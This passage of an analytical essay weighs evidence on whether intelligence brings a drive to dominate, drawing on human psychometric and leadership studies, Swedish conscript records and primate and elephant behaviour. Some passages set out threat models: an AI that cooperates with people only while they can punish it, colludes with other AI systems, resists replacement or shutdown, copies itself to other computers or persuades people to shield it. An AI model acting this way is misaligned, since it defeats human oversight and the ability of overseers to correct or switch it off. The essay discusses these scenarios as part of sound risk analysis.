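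In *The Association of Cognitive Ability with Right-wing Ideological Attitudes and Prejudice*, Onraet, Van Hiel and colleagues (2015) pooled earlier samples and found that cognitive ability correlates at −0.20 with right-wing attitudes (67 samples, 84,017 people) and at −0.19 with prejudice (23 samples, 27,011 people). Both are stronger than almost any of the personality correlations, and at first sight they suggest that intelligent people are less keen on domination.

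However, the −0.20 averages only authoritarianism (−0.30), dogmatism (−0.17) and conservatism (−0.13), not SDO. Onraet and colleagues give no pooled figure for SDO because very few studies had measured it alongside ability, and they say those few don't justify a strong claim about the link's strength or direction. One study followed adolescents for five years and found a weaker link between ability and SDO than between ability and authoritarianism.

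In another, *Reasoning Ability and Ideology* (2014), Choma, Hodson and colleagues tested 198 people and found no relation between SDO and arithmetic reasoning. People who scored higher on authoritarianism were worse at recognising how categories nest inside one another, but people who scored higher on SDO were not. With a sample this small, a measured correlation of about zero means the true one could easily be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.14, a range that includes most of the figures in the table above.

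Authoritarianism can't substitute for SDO either. The usual scale has three parts: uncritical submission to authorities, attachment to traditional norms, and aggression towards people who break them. A person who scores low may simply dislike taking orders, and could still want to give them. Part of the −0.30 may therefore reflect intelligent people's reluctance to submit, which isn't evidence of whether they want others to submit to them.

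Taking charge and favouring hierarchy between groups also don't always go together. Dominance concerns a person's own place among the people they deal with, while SDO concerns how society should rank whole groups, including groups to which the person doesn't belong. A trade-union organiser who runs every meeting, talks over her colleagues and devotes her life to reducing inequality would score high on dominance and low on SDO. A quiet clerk who has never led anything but believes that some peoples were born to rule others would score low on dominance and high on SDO. Intelligence could easily go with slightly more of one trait and slightly less of the other.

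The attitude findings may also depend on where the studies were done. Most come from Western countries, where educated opinion mostly disapproves of prejudice. Onraet and colleagues discuss the possibility that intelligent people are better at noticing which views their society rewards, and adopt them. They mention a 1990 study of white South African students in which the more able students held more conservative and traditional views on some of the tests. This is a single study with mixed results. But if the explanation is right, whether intelligent people favour equality or domination depends on which of these their society rewards. This would matter for AI systems, which learn their habits from human writing and from whatever their training rewards.

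### Does intelligence favour cooperation?

A more hopeful idea is that intelligent agents will cooperate because they can see how much they would lose by fighting. Although the table shows zero correlation between ability and self-reported cooperation, experiments in which people play for money support the idea under certain conditions.

The usual test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without consulting, whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets £4 if both cooperate and £2 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets £7 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so two selfish players end up with £2 each instead of £4. If they will play again, they have a reason to cooperate, because a player who cheats now may lose the other's cooperation later.

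Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used a game of this kind. Participants first took a test in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern. The researchers then divided them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group without telling them the basis for the split. Participants played only against members of their own group. After each round there was a 75 percent chance of another round with the same partner. When a game ended, players started another with a new partner.

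The two groups cooperated at similar rates at first. As they gained experience, the higher-scoring group rose to almost full cooperation, while cooperation in the lower-scoring group declined. Much of the difference arose because lower-scoring players were somewhat less consistent about cooperating with a partner who had just cooperated. These small lapses added up as partners reacted to them. The researchers also grouped players by personality, and found that agreeableness and conscientiousness had only a temporary effect on cooperation.

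In another version of the experiment, the chance of a further round was only 50 percent, and the higher-scoring group cooperated no more than the lower-scoring one. The more intelligent players evidently cooperated when the game was likely to last long enough to make it worthwhile, rather than out of a general fondness for cooperation.

The £4 game shows the logic, although the payoffs in the experiment were different. Suppose your partner cooperates until you cheat and then cheats for ever after. With a 75 percent chance of another round, a game lasts four rounds on average:

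cooperating throughout: 4 × £4 = £16

cheating throughout: £7 + 3 × £2 = £13

With a 50 percent chance, it lasts two rounds on average:

cooperating throughout: 2 × £4 = £8

cheating throughout: £7 + 1 × £2 = £9

The same selfish player should cooperate in the longer game and cheat in the shorter one. Someone who can work this out will earn more in both.

The threat of retaliation does all the work in this calculation. Suppose the partner retaliates only with probability p, because he may fail to notice that he has been cheated or may be unable to do anything about it, and otherwise goes on cooperating. In the longer game, cheating throughout now brings in

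£7 + 3 × [p × £2 + (1 − p) × £7] = £28 − £15p

This is more than £16 whenever p is below 0.8. Against a partner who never retaliates, cheating earns £28. A more intelligent player would see this sooner, so the same intelligence that led to cooperation between equals would lead to exploitation here, even though the player's goals are the same.

Proto and colleagues matched people with partners of similar ability, who could always retaliate. People can also retaliate against today's AI systems by correcting them, retraining them or switching them off. But the abilities that worry Carlsmith, such as hacking and persuasion, would make punishment less likely by helping a system avoid detection or make retaliation fail. A system with no reason to value people's welfare for its own sake might then cooperate with them only as long as they could punish it.

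An AI system might also keep cooperating with other AI systems that could still punish it. People who collude to fix prices, for example, cooperate successfully at their customers' expense. Cooperation among intelligent players should reassure outsiders only if the players care about them or have reason to fear them.

### From people to machines

All the personality and attitude figures are self-reported. Correcting for measurement error removes the effect of random noise, but not a bias in one direction. If intelligent people are better at guessing which answers look good, they may hide their Machiavellianism from a researcher and exaggerate their leadership to an employer. The samples that Anglim and colleagues pooled included job applicants as well as students.

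Onraet and colleagues doubt that such bias explains their results. Similar correlations appear in young children, who tend to speak their minds, and people don't need to be very intelligent to know they aren't supposed to admit to prejudice. This reply works less well for dominance, where the flattering answer isn't obvious, since some people are proud of being forceful and others are embarrassed by it.

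The questionnaires also don't separate wanting power for its own sake from wanting it as a means. A doctor who wants control of a hospital's budget so that she can shorten its waiting lists may agree that she likes to take charge, and so may a colleague who just enjoys being feared. The 0.11 therefore mixes the drive to dominate with practical reasons for seeking control and with confidence.

Many studies may also understate correlations because they recruit students or other volunteers, who differ less in ability than the public does. For example, a correlation of 0.11 among students whose scores vary only 60 percent as much as everyone else's would correspond to about 0.18 in the whole population. *Of Anchors & Sails* doesn't correct for this. The effect on its figure for dominance is probably small, however, because the figure is almost the same with and without Project Talent, which was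 a representative survey.

The human evidence covers a narrow range of intelligence compared with what AI might reach, and it doesn't justify predictions far outside that range. Someone could argue that even a weak relation becomes alarming if intelligence rises far enough. By the arithmetic used above, a machine 20 standard deviations above the human average in ability would be 2.2 above it in dominance, higher than about 98.6 percent of people. But the same arithmetic puts the machine 2.2 standard deviations below average in grandiosity and intimidation, so it would be both bossier and less bullying than nearly everyone. Anglim and colleagues found little evidence that relations between intelligence and personality curve within the range they studied, but no human study can show whether they stay straight at levels of ability no person has had.

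Even a well-measured correlation between intelligence and the desire for power describes only differences among people, who all share primate ancestry and hormones such as testosterone. If an AI system did want to dominate, we could not use the human figures to estimate how strong that desire was.

The same limitation applies to the reassuring conclusion. Almost every adult can talk, so intelligence barely predicts which adults can. Yet no animal without something like a human mind has learned to hold a conversation. A desire to dominate could in principle be similar, appearing in any mind above some level of intelligence and varying above that level for unrelated reasons. The correlation among people would then be close to zero even though intelligence was the source of the desire. There is no particular reason to believe this, and the near-zero correlations make it less likely that intelligence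 is the source. But ruling it out would require comparing minds that differ in intelligence far more than people do.

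## Whether more intelligent people gain power

Wanting power and getting it don't always go together, and LeCun has made claims about both. According to The Decoder, he said that even among humans the smartest are not the ones who dominate, and that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. The remark about companies is true, but it could be true even if intelligence helped people considerably in becoming the boss, and most of the evidence suggests that it does help. This evidence concerns whether intelligence makes an agent able to dominate, and has little bearing on whether the agent would want to.

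### Leadership

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) pooled 151 samples from 96 sources. The correlation between intelligence and leadership was 0.21, or 0.27 after correcting for restricted range. The correction allows for samples of people, such as officers or managers, who differ less in ability than the general public.

Both figures are well above the 0.11 correlation between general mental ability and dominance as a personality trait, but considerably lower than earlier researchers had thought. Judge said in the University of Florida's *In Picking Leaders, Intelligence Secondary To Personality, UF Study Shows* (2004) that intelligence helps a leader but "in and of itself is not enough".

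Leadership in these studies includes both emerging as a group's leader and doing the job well, which is different from having power. A popular team captain might score higher than a feared tycoon. The correlation was stronger in studies that asked people how intelligent the leader seemed than in studies that used written tests, perhaps because people assume that whoever is in charge must be clever.

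The 0.27 is still good enough to check LeCun's observation against. Take 1,000 people at random, and suppose that intelligence and leadership both follow bell curves. The smartest of the 1,000 will typically be about 3.24 standard deviations above average. Her expected leadership is

0.27 × 3.24 = 0.87 standard deviations above average

which is near the 81st percentile, so about 190 people would be better leaders than she is. She has roughly a 1 in 15 chance of being among the ten best leaders, compared with 1 in 100 for someone picked at random. Similarly, the best leader of the 1,000 has an expected IQ of

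100 + 15 × 0.87 = 113

and about 190 of the 1,000 would score higher than that. An observer who saw this leader surrounded by smarter subordinates might conclude that intelligence has nothing to do with leadership, although the example assumes that it does. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the best leader's expected IQ would be only 124, and about 50 people would score higher.

### The Swedish records

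Records from Sweden come closer to measuring power. For decades the Swedish military tested nearly every young man at about 18 and gave him a cognitive score from 1 to 9, with an average of about 5 and a standard deviation of about 2. Researchers later matched the scores to records of who held office and who ran companies. Better scores led to better military postings, so the men had reason to try. Because they took the test long before they had power, holding power can't have raised their scores.

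The first four rows of the table come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of candidates for local councils and parliament. The rest come from *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2015), which followed 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The average man scored 5.1 in the first study and 5.2 in the second. The figures in the last column are approximate because they treat a standard deviation as 15 IQ points.

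| Group of Swedish men | Average cognitive score | Lead over the average man, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuccessful candidates for local councils | 5.6 | 4 |
| Local councillors | 6.0 | 7 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 10 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 13 |
| Chief executives of small companies | 6.0 | 6 |
| Chief executives of large companies | 7.2 | 16 |
| Lawyers | 6.7 | 12 |
| Engineers | 7.1 | 15 |
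| Medical doctors | 7.5 | 18 |

In politics, the scores rise with the level of office. This surprised some economists, whose models had predicted that able people would avoid politics because they could earn more elsewhere. In 96 percent of municipalities, the elected politicians scored higher than the average resident. But the scores don't follow power exactly. Dal Bó and colleagues note that Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, yet members of parliament score higher.

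Well-off parents might have given these men both their high scores and their political careers. To check this, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings. The politicians' cognitive scores exceeded their siblings' by 70 percent as much as they exceeded the general population's, so family background can account for only about 30 percent of the politicians' lead over the population.

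The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of more than about $1.2 billion) scored higher in cognitive ability than 83 percent of men. About 17 percent of these executives were in the top 4 percent of the population, so men in that group were about four times as likely as the average man to run a large company. Most of the executives, however, were outside that group.

Psychologists also interviewed the conscripts and scored them on qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Adams and colleagues found that this score predicted who would become a chief executive nearly twice as strongly as the cognitive score did. Height also helped, with each extra centimetre counting for about as much as 0.9 IQ points. Even combining all three traits doesn't single out the people at the top. For every chief executive of a large company,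 more than 100 men in management had a better combination of traits than the median large-company chief.

Some men became chief executives through family ownership, a route that required less ability. Among companies of similar size, heirs who ran their family's firm scored about 4 IQ points lower than chief executives of firms without family owners. Founders who ran their own family firms scored nearly as low.

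These studies cover only men's test scores, in one peaceful democracy where running for office costs candidates very little. Intelligence might matter more or less where power depends on money or violence. Neither study measured how much the men wanted control over others. Dal Bó and colleagues cite research suggesting that Swedes go into politics mainly because they care about policy or enjoy the company of the people involved.

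### Too clever to follow

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, found that ratings of good leadership rose with a manager's IQ up to about 120 and then fell. They studied 379 middle managers, most of them from seven multinational companies, and had both ratings and intelligence scores for 171. About eight people rated each manager, mostly subordinates but also colleagues and superiors.

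Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985. He assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to about one standard deviation cleverer than they are, but that beyond this the leader's language and plans go over their heads. He also assumed that anyone cleverer than the leader is a likely critic. For a leader who is z standard deviations above the group's average, this gives

influence = share of the group between z − 1 and z, minus share of the group above z

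If a leader's intelligence is average for the group (z = 0), 34 percent of the group can follow him and 50 percent might criticise him, so his result is 34 − 50 = −16. At z = 1.2 the result is 31 − 12 = 19, the highest possible. At z = 3 he has almost no critics, but only 2 percent of the group can follow him. The best IQ for a leader is therefore 18 points (1.2 standard deviations) above the group's average. Antonakis and colleagues put the average IQ of the managers' subordinates at about 106, so they expected a peak near 124, a little higher than the one they found.

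This is one fairly small study of how people perceive their managers. Antonakis and colleagues note that raters may mark down an effective leader, and they expect the peak to come at a higher level of intelligence for chief executives. They also discuss American presidents, whose estimated intelligence correlates at 0.55 with historians' ratings of their performance, although the brightest presidents won their elections by the narrowest margins. This evidence suggests that voters are a little wary of very clever candidates, but that intelligence helps a president once in office. The 0.55 may be too high, however, because the intelligence estimates and the performance ratings both depend on the historical record, and a president who succeeded may look cleverer in hindsight.

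The penalty for being too clever may offer little protection against a superintelligent machine, even if few people could follow its thinking. Simonton's theory assumes that leaders don't adapt what they say to less intelligent listeners, because doing so would seem condescending to them and unsophisticated to everyone else. Antonakis and colleagues accept that if a leader could simplify a message without losing anyone's respect, extra intelligence would never reduce his influence. A chatbot could come close to doing this, because it can explain the same plan to a teenager and a physicist in separate conversations, and neither has to see what it told the other.

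### Respect and fear

People can also gain influence without being admired or even liked. Cheng, Tracy and colleagues (2013), in *Two Ways to the Top*, gave groups of strangers a task and then asked the members to rate one another. Some members had relied on intimidation (dominance) and others on respect for their knowledge (prestige). Group members and outside observers saw both kinds of member as more influential, and a separate behavioural measure showed that both had more effect on what others did. The group liked the prestigious members but not the dominant ones. In a second study, eye tracking showed that people watching videos of the groups looked more at members who were high in either dominance or prestige.

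Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two businessmen. Henry Ford II ran the car company his grandfather had founded, was notorious for humiliating employees, and liked to remind anyone who contradicted him that his name was on the building. The investor Warren Buffett is known for trusting his managers, and executives travel to Nebraska to ask him for advice.

Intelligence should help people gain prestige more than dominance, because people earn prestige through skill and knowledge but can intimidate others without knowing much. This may partly explain why intelligence and leadership correlate only modestly. An AI system with no ability or wish to frighten anyone could therefore still become very influential, because people would keep asking for its advice and following it. A drive to submit, like the one LeCun wants to build into machines, would not prevent this.

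### Einstein, von Neumann and the Nuremberg defendants

LeCun's example, Einstein, is a good one in some ways. In 1952, after Israel's first president died, the Israeli government offered Einstein the post. He declined, explaining that he had neither the aptitude nor the experience for dealing with people and carrying out official duties. But the presidency was largely ceremonial, so he wasn't turning down much power. He received the offer because of his fame as a physicist, which shows that a brilliant person can be offered high office without seeking it. He also used his influence when he thought it mattered, as in 1939, when he signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one.

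The mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the quickest thinker they had ever met, was much closer to power. He helped design the plutonium bomb and sat on the committee that recommended Japanese cities as targets. He later led a committee that urged the United States to speed up development of long-range nuclear missiles, and he joined the Atomic Energy Commission in 1955. He never ran for office, and the presidents he advised were far less able at mathematics than he was. His career fits LeCun's picture of brilliant staff serving a less brilliant boss, but it also shows how much such staff can influence a government's biggest decisions.

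The Nuremberg defendants seem to be evidence to the contrary. Gustave Gilbert, a psychologist at the prison, gave intelligence tests to 21 leading Nazis. Their IQ scores averaged 128 and ranged from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank whom the court acquitted. Hermann Göring scored 138. The test adjusted for age, which raised the older men's scores.

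These scores show that highly intelligent people can serve a murderous regime, but not that their intelligence led them to do so. Gilbert tested men who had reached the top of a state, and the Swedish records show that people near the top of a peaceful democracy also have above-average scores. To find out whether intelligence made Germans more likely to become Nazi leaders, researchers would have to compare these men with equally intelligent Germans who stayed out of the party.

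Einstein and Göring show that some brilliant people don't seek power and others do, but hand-picked cases can't show how common either kind of person is. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, the 100 most intelligent count as brilliant and the 100 best leaders count as powerful. About 10 people would be both if intelligence and leadership were unrelated, and about 20 would be both if the correlation were 0.27. Either way, at least 10 brilliant people would have power and at least 80 would not, which is enough to fill a list of examples of either kind, so the lists would look much the same whether or not intelligence helped people gain power.

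Fame also distorts the choice of examples. People remember Einstein for his physics, so he comes to mind as an example of intelligence. If someone equally gifted had gone into politics at 20, we would probably remember them as a politician and not consider them when asking what geniuses want.

### Bosses with smarter staff

LeCun uses the observation that bosses are often less intelligent than their staff mainly to predict how people will live with AI. According to Entrepreneur magazine, he told an Nvidia conference that everyone would be the boss of a superintelligent staff. He said he likes working with people smarter than he is.

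The Swedish records partly support him. In 2011 the average member of parliament had a cognitive score of 6.4 and the average doctor 7.4, yet doctors obey the laws that parliament makes. But this gap is only about 8 IQ points, and managing slightly cleverer staff is weak evidence that people could manage vastly cleverer ones.

The gap was wider in a few historical cases, such as when children inherited a throne. Christina became queen of Sweden in 1632 at five. Five senior officials, led by the chancellor Axel Oxenstierna, governed for her and gave up their authority when she turned 18. Edward V became king of England in 1483 at 12. His uncle Richard, who was supposed to protect him and govern on his behalf, took the crown within three months. Neither child could have stopped a determined adult, but in Sweden five officials shared the power, and any one of them who tried to seize the throne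 would have had to overcome the others.

LeCun answers that AI systems won't want to be in charge. Human employers seldom have to rely only on their employees not wanting power. A finance director who is cleverer than her chief executive might want the company's money for herself, but several things would still discourage her from taking it.

She could go to prison. The law would also apply to the companies that build and use AI, and could require them to test their systems or shut them down. But it can't deter the AI itself in the way it deters her, because software has no liberty to lose. The nearest equivalent to prison is retraining the AI or switching it off. That threat deters only a system that would rather avoid these things and, like the threat of retaliation in the £4 game, only while it is credible.

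The finance director is also not much stronger than anyone else. She has one body and needs sleep, and to do anything ambitious she needs accomplices, who might refuse or report her. A far more capable AI could run many copies of itself and might need no human help. At first it would depend on electricity and chips in buildings that people control. This is a serious weakness, but it would matter less if the AI could move to other people's computers or persuade people to protect it. Other AI systems of similar strength might hold it back, as Christina's regents could hold one another back, unless the systems worked together.

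An employee's interests overlap with her company's. She loses her salary if it goes bankrupt and her savings if the economy collapses. She also has friends at work and a reputation to protect. An AI would have none of these interests unless its makers gave them to it or it picked them up in training. An employer can take some shared interests for granted when hiring a person, so the success of ordinary companies doesn't show that anyone can create such interests in a machine.

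Finally, the company can replace her. The Swedish figures show that many able managers are available even for the most senior jobs. Replacement may be the most effective check on today's AI, because a developer can withdraw a model far more easily than a company can dismiss a director. It would work less well if people forgot how to do the work themselves, or if every available replacement was a similar system with similar faults. An AI with a long-running goal would also have a reason to prevent its replacement, just as the coffee robot has a reason to disable its switch.

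All of this assumes that the boss can tell when something is wrong. LeCun compares AI systems to doctoral students, but in his conversation with Manyika he notes that a student, unlike an AI system, is supposed to become independent eventually. He also says there that a lab director who wants breakthroughs should give researchers "a very long leash" and mostly get out of their way. This works with students because their supervisor knows the subject well enough to judge the result, or can ask another expert who does. If AI were better than people in every field, no human expert could judge its work reliably. People could still tell the AI what to work on, as LeCun expects, but they would increasingly have to rely on it, or on other AI systems, to find out whether it had done what they asked.

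## Intelligence and dominance in other species and in human evolution

Species differ in intelligence far more than people do, so comparing them can test the link between intelligence and dominance in a way that studies of people can't. If intelligence itself produced a drive to dominate, the most intelligent animals should be the most domineering. In Scientific American, Zador and LeCun offered elephants and orangutans as counterexamples. Female Asian elephants, they wrote, live in tightly cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek dominance. Males of both species fight over females. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking is "more correlated with testosterone than with intelligence".

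Field biologists can check most of this. But they judge dominance by watching which animal gives way, so they can't tell whether the other animal likes being dominant or only wants the food.

### Elephants

*Fission–fusion processes weaken dominance networks of female Asian elephants* (de Silva, Schmid and Wittemyer, 2016) compares how firmly females rank one another among Asian elephants at Uda Walawe National Park in Sri Lanka and African savannah elephants around Samburu in Kenya. It uses records of encounters in which one female dominated another, for example by chasing her or taking her place at a waterhole.

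| | Uda Walawe (Asian elephants) | Samburu (African elephants) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent watching chosen animals | 1,923 | 1,161 |
| Dominance encounters | 75 | 264 |
| Females involved | 74 | 66 |
| Encounters in which a younger female beat an older one | 19% | 8% |
| Average yearly rainfall | 1,510 mm | 350 mm |

The Sri Lankan count is low even though, unlike the Kenyan count, it included submissive gestures such as backing away. In a clear hierarchy, if elephant A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. The Samburu elephants fitted this pattern better than chance would predict, but the Uda Walawe elephants did not. Older Asian females had only a weak tendency to beat younger ones. Zador and LeCun were therefore right that these Asian elephants lack a clear hierarchy.

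They were wrong about the tightly cooperative groups. Females at Uda Walawe kept splitting up and rejoining one another, and observers saw lone adult females far more often than in Kenya. De Silva and colleagues argue that this looseness keeps the hierarchy weak. Food and water are fairly plentiful and no predator in the park threatens an elephant, so a female who would lose a contest can feed somewhere else. Around Samburu, water is scarcer and calves need protection, so the elephants stay together and have more to compete for.

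The two elephant species separated about six million years ago, and there is no obvious reason to think either is much more intelligent. The comparison therefore supports the claim that intelligence doesn't determine dominance. But it doesn't support testosterone as the alternative explanation, because all the elephants compared were female.

The hierarchy could also be stronger than it looks. Mongabay's *Asian elephant herds lack clear matriarchs strict hierarchies* (2016) quotes a researcher who warned that elephants might settle their ranks through scent, posture or infrasound, which human observers would miss. De Silva and colleagues think a strong hidden hierarchy is unlikely because the females spend so little time together. The team did see physical fights when elephants from unfamiliar groups met.

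### Orangutans

The claim about female orangutans is well supported. *Possible Male Infanticide in Wild Orangutans and a Re-evaluation of Infanticide Risk* (Knott, Scott and colleagues, 2019) reports 97 incidents of aggression between females in 7,041 follows (periods of up to a day in which researchers track one animal) at Gunung Palung in Borneo. None of the incidents involved physical contact. Females do fight physically, but rarely. At Tuanan, also in Borneo, a young female attacked an older one, a male joined in, and the older female died.

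Zador and LeCun wrote that competing male orangutans "occasionally fight", which is accurate about the frequency of fights but understates the harm. *Reproductive success of Bornean orangutan males* reports that in 15 years at Tuanan there were only 132 hostile encounters in which observers could identify both males. Yet at Gunung Palung, 81 percent of the males followed for at least five days had wounds from other orangutans, and some had lost eyes. Knott and colleagues also describe a young mother who lost her infant and part of her foot, probably in an attack by a male.

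Male orangutans seldom fight, partly because they keep apart. Some adult males grow large cheek pads, called flanges, and give calls that carry for more than a kilometre, which helps others stay out of their way. According to *Variation in developmental arrest among male orangutans*, a dominant flanged male on Sumatra can keep a fertile female almost entirely to himself for weeks. A weaker flanged male who calls for a mate is likely to attract the dominant one, who chases him off.

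In his debate with Russell, LeCun cited orangutans as non-social animals that don't try to dominate, but males do try when a mate is at stake. The difference between the sexes is better evidence than the species' solitary life for his general view that intelligence doesn't in itself bring a desire to dominate. Male and female orangutans presumably have much the same intelligence, but only the males regularly wound each other over rank and mates.

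### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos are each other's closest relatives, and their abilities are very similar. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) compared 106 chimpanzees and 34 bonobos on 16 tasks, grouped into six scales. The species differed on only two scales. Chimpanzees scored about 65 percent on using tools and understanding physical causes, against 51 percent for bonobos. Bonobos scored about 53 percent on following a person's gaze and working out what the person was trying to do, against 40 percent for chimpanzees.

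Chimpanzees and bonobos divide power between the sexes very differently. A male chimpanzee dominates all the females before he is fully mature. Male bonobos are also larger than females, but in *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that males gave way in 61 percent of 1,786 male-female conflicts across six wild communities. Females often attacked together, and 85 percent of their coalitions targeted males. Females tended to have more power where they formed coalitions more often.

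Even among bonobos, the share of conflicts in which males gave way ranged from 18 percent in one community and year to 100 percent in another. Differences in intelligence could hardly explain such a range within one species.

Bonobos only partly deserve their reputation for gentleness. According to *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, the difference between the two species is in which sex they attack, although conflicts between chimpanzee groups can be lethal. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes the first recorded death of a bonobo infant after an encounter between groups, in which five females and a male from the other group attacked the infant's mother.

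A wider comparison of primates also shows no sign that cleverer species have stricter hierarchies. Duke Health's *Apes, not Monkeys, Ace IQ Tests* reports that great apes consistently do better than monkeys and lemurs on a variety of intelligence tests. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* (Spicher, Huchard and Lukas, 2026) measured the steepness of 156 hierarchies in 38 species of monkeys and apes. Steepness runs from 0 to 1 and is high when higher-ranking animals reliably beat lower-ranking ones. It averaged 0.76 for apes, 0.80 for American monkeys and 0.84 for the monkeys of Africa and Asia.

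Apes did not have the steepest dominance hierarchies in the sample, which counts against the idea that intelligence makes animals domineering. But the sample contains only four ape species, and measured steepness depends heavily on how many encounters observers recorded. Closely related species can also differ greatly. Female rhesus macaques follow strict rules of submission and rarely reconcile after a conflict, whereas female Tonkean macaques often retaliate and then reconcile.

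### Testosterone

In the mid-nineteenth century, the researcher Berthold removed the testes of young cockerels, and they did not develop normal aggression. When he transplanted a testis into a castrated bird, it grew up as aggressive as other cockerels. Geniole, Bird and colleagues recount this experiment in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* before turning to people, in whom the effect is much harder to find.

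The meta-analysis pooled three kinds of studies. In studies of people's usual testosterone levels, the correlation with aggression was 0.071 for men and 0.002 for women. If both measures follow bell curves, about 52 percent of men with above-average testosterone are also above average in aggression, compared with 50 percent if there were no link. Short-term changes in testosterone correlated somewhat more strongly with aggression in men (0.162), but hardly at all in women (0.010). These correlations don't show that testosterone causes aggression, because competition and provocation can also raise testosterone. In experiments where researchers gave people the hormone, the correlation was 0.046, with a plausible range of −0.015 to 0.108, which includes zero.

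Anabolic steroids, synthetic relatives of testosterone, have a clearer effect. *Anabolic-androgenic steroid administration increases self-reported aggression in healthy males* (Chegeni, Pallesen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 12 randomised trials with 562 men.

Zador and LeCun's comparison therefore doesn't hold up for differences among people. General mental ability correlates with dominance as a personality trait at 0.09 before correction, slightly higher than the correlation of 0.071 between men's usual testosterone levels and their aggression. This doesn't mean intelligence matters more, because both correlations are tiny and aggression, which means trying to harm someone, is different from taking charge.

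Testosterone could still help explain differences between the sexes, because men typically have far more of it than women. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* describes how males periodically enter musth, a reproductive state that begins with a surge of testosterone and related hormones. But if testosterone created hierarchies, we would expect males to have stricter ones, and Spicher and colleagues found no difference between the sexes in the steepness of their hierarchies, which averaged 0.84 for females and 0.81 for males. Testosterone may affect how readily and violently animals fight without determining whether they form a hierarchy.

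Biologists expect strong hierarchies where animals compete for something that a few of them can keep for themselves, such as a waterhole in dry country. AI systems that needed the same scarce chips could be in a similar position, so their lack of testosterone is less reassuring than it may seem.

### Did rivalry make primates clever?

Zador and LeCun accept that intelligence was key to social dominance among our ancestors. Some biologists go further and argue that rivalry is part of the reason primates became intelligent. This idea is best known as Machiavellian intelligence, after the 1988 collection of that name by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. On this hypothesis, an animal that lives in a permanent group competes with companions who are trying to outwit it, so it does better if it can remember who is allied with whom and predict how others will react. As each generation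 becomes a little cleverer, the next needs to be cleverer still to gain the same advantage.

Byrne and Whiten had seen a possible example of this among baboons in South Africa. A young baboon came upon an adult female who had just dug up some food. He looked around and screamed as if she had hurt him. His mother, who ranked higher than the other female, chased her away, and he ate the food.

Experiments with chimpanzees also fit the hypothesis. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Brian Hare found that chimpanzees were brilliant at deceiving and competing with one another but poor at using a helpful cue from someone else. Human infants can already use such cues.

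Other explanations of primate intelligence, such as diet, give rivalry a smaller role. Ripe fruit is scattered through a forest and soon gone, so an animal that lives on it benefits from remembering where each tree is and when it will fruit. Alex DeCasien and colleagues found in 2017 that diet predicted brain size across more than 140 primate species, while group size and other measures of social life did not. However, brain size is an imperfect guide to ability. *The lemur baseline* found that lemurs did about as well as monkeys and apes on social tasks, even though a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's.

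Another explanation is learning from others. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared chimpanzees and orangutans with children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on physical problems but far better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching somebody else. The researchers argue that these social skills evolved so that people could take part in a group's culture and exchange knowledge.

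The Machiavellian hypothesis has trouble explaining orangutans, which are about as clever as chimpanzees but spend much of their time alone. Its defenders can answer that orangutans' ancestors may have been more sociable. All three explanations could be partly true.

Even if our intelligence evolved through rivalry, it wouldn't follow that being intelligent makes us want to compete. The human shoulder is so mobile partly because our ancestors climbed and hung from branches, but a mobile shoulder doesn't make anyone want to climb trees. People use it to throw balls and paint ceilings. Similarly, the baboon had to predict what his mother would do for his trick to work, and a nurse uses a more developed form of that ability to work out what is distressing a patient who can't speak.

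Natural selection may well have given primates both the ability to outwit rivals and the desire to do so, since either would be less useful without the other. Among people, however, Machiavellianism has almost no correlation with general mental ability, which suggests that the desire and the ability vary largely independently.

An ability that arose for harmless reasons can be used for rivalry, just as one that evolved for rivalry can be used for kindness. For example, a language model that learns to predict what people will say next acquires some of the knowledge needed to deceive them, although the prediction task involves no competition.

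### Clever enough to lose

An experiment with rhesus macaques shows that test performance can be a misleading guide to whether rank and intelligence go together in monkeys. High-ranking monkeys often appear to do better on tests, as one would expect if the two were linked. Drea and Wallen (1999), in *Low-status monkeys “play dumb” when learning in mixed social groups*, trained a colony of 55 to separate on command into high-ranking and low-ranking families. The monkeys then had to learn which colours went with food. They faced one problem with the whole colony present and another in their separate groups. The researchers later swapped the settings, so that the monkeys met each problem in both.

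Monkeys from high-ranking families did well throughout. Those from low-ranking families did well only when the high-ranking monkeys were absent, whichever setting they had learned in. They knew the answers but did not always act on them. The high-ranking monkeys rarely attacked them, so Drea and Wallen concluded that the low-ranking monkeys were probably holding back voluntarily.

The experiment suggests that rank affected how much of their knowledge the monkeys used. An observer who tested only the whole colony would have concluded that higher-ranking monkeys had greater ability. The experiment also shows that learning can help an animal submit as well as dominate, since a monkey that knows where the food is may also have learned when it is safer not to take it.

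### Groups that unite against a bully

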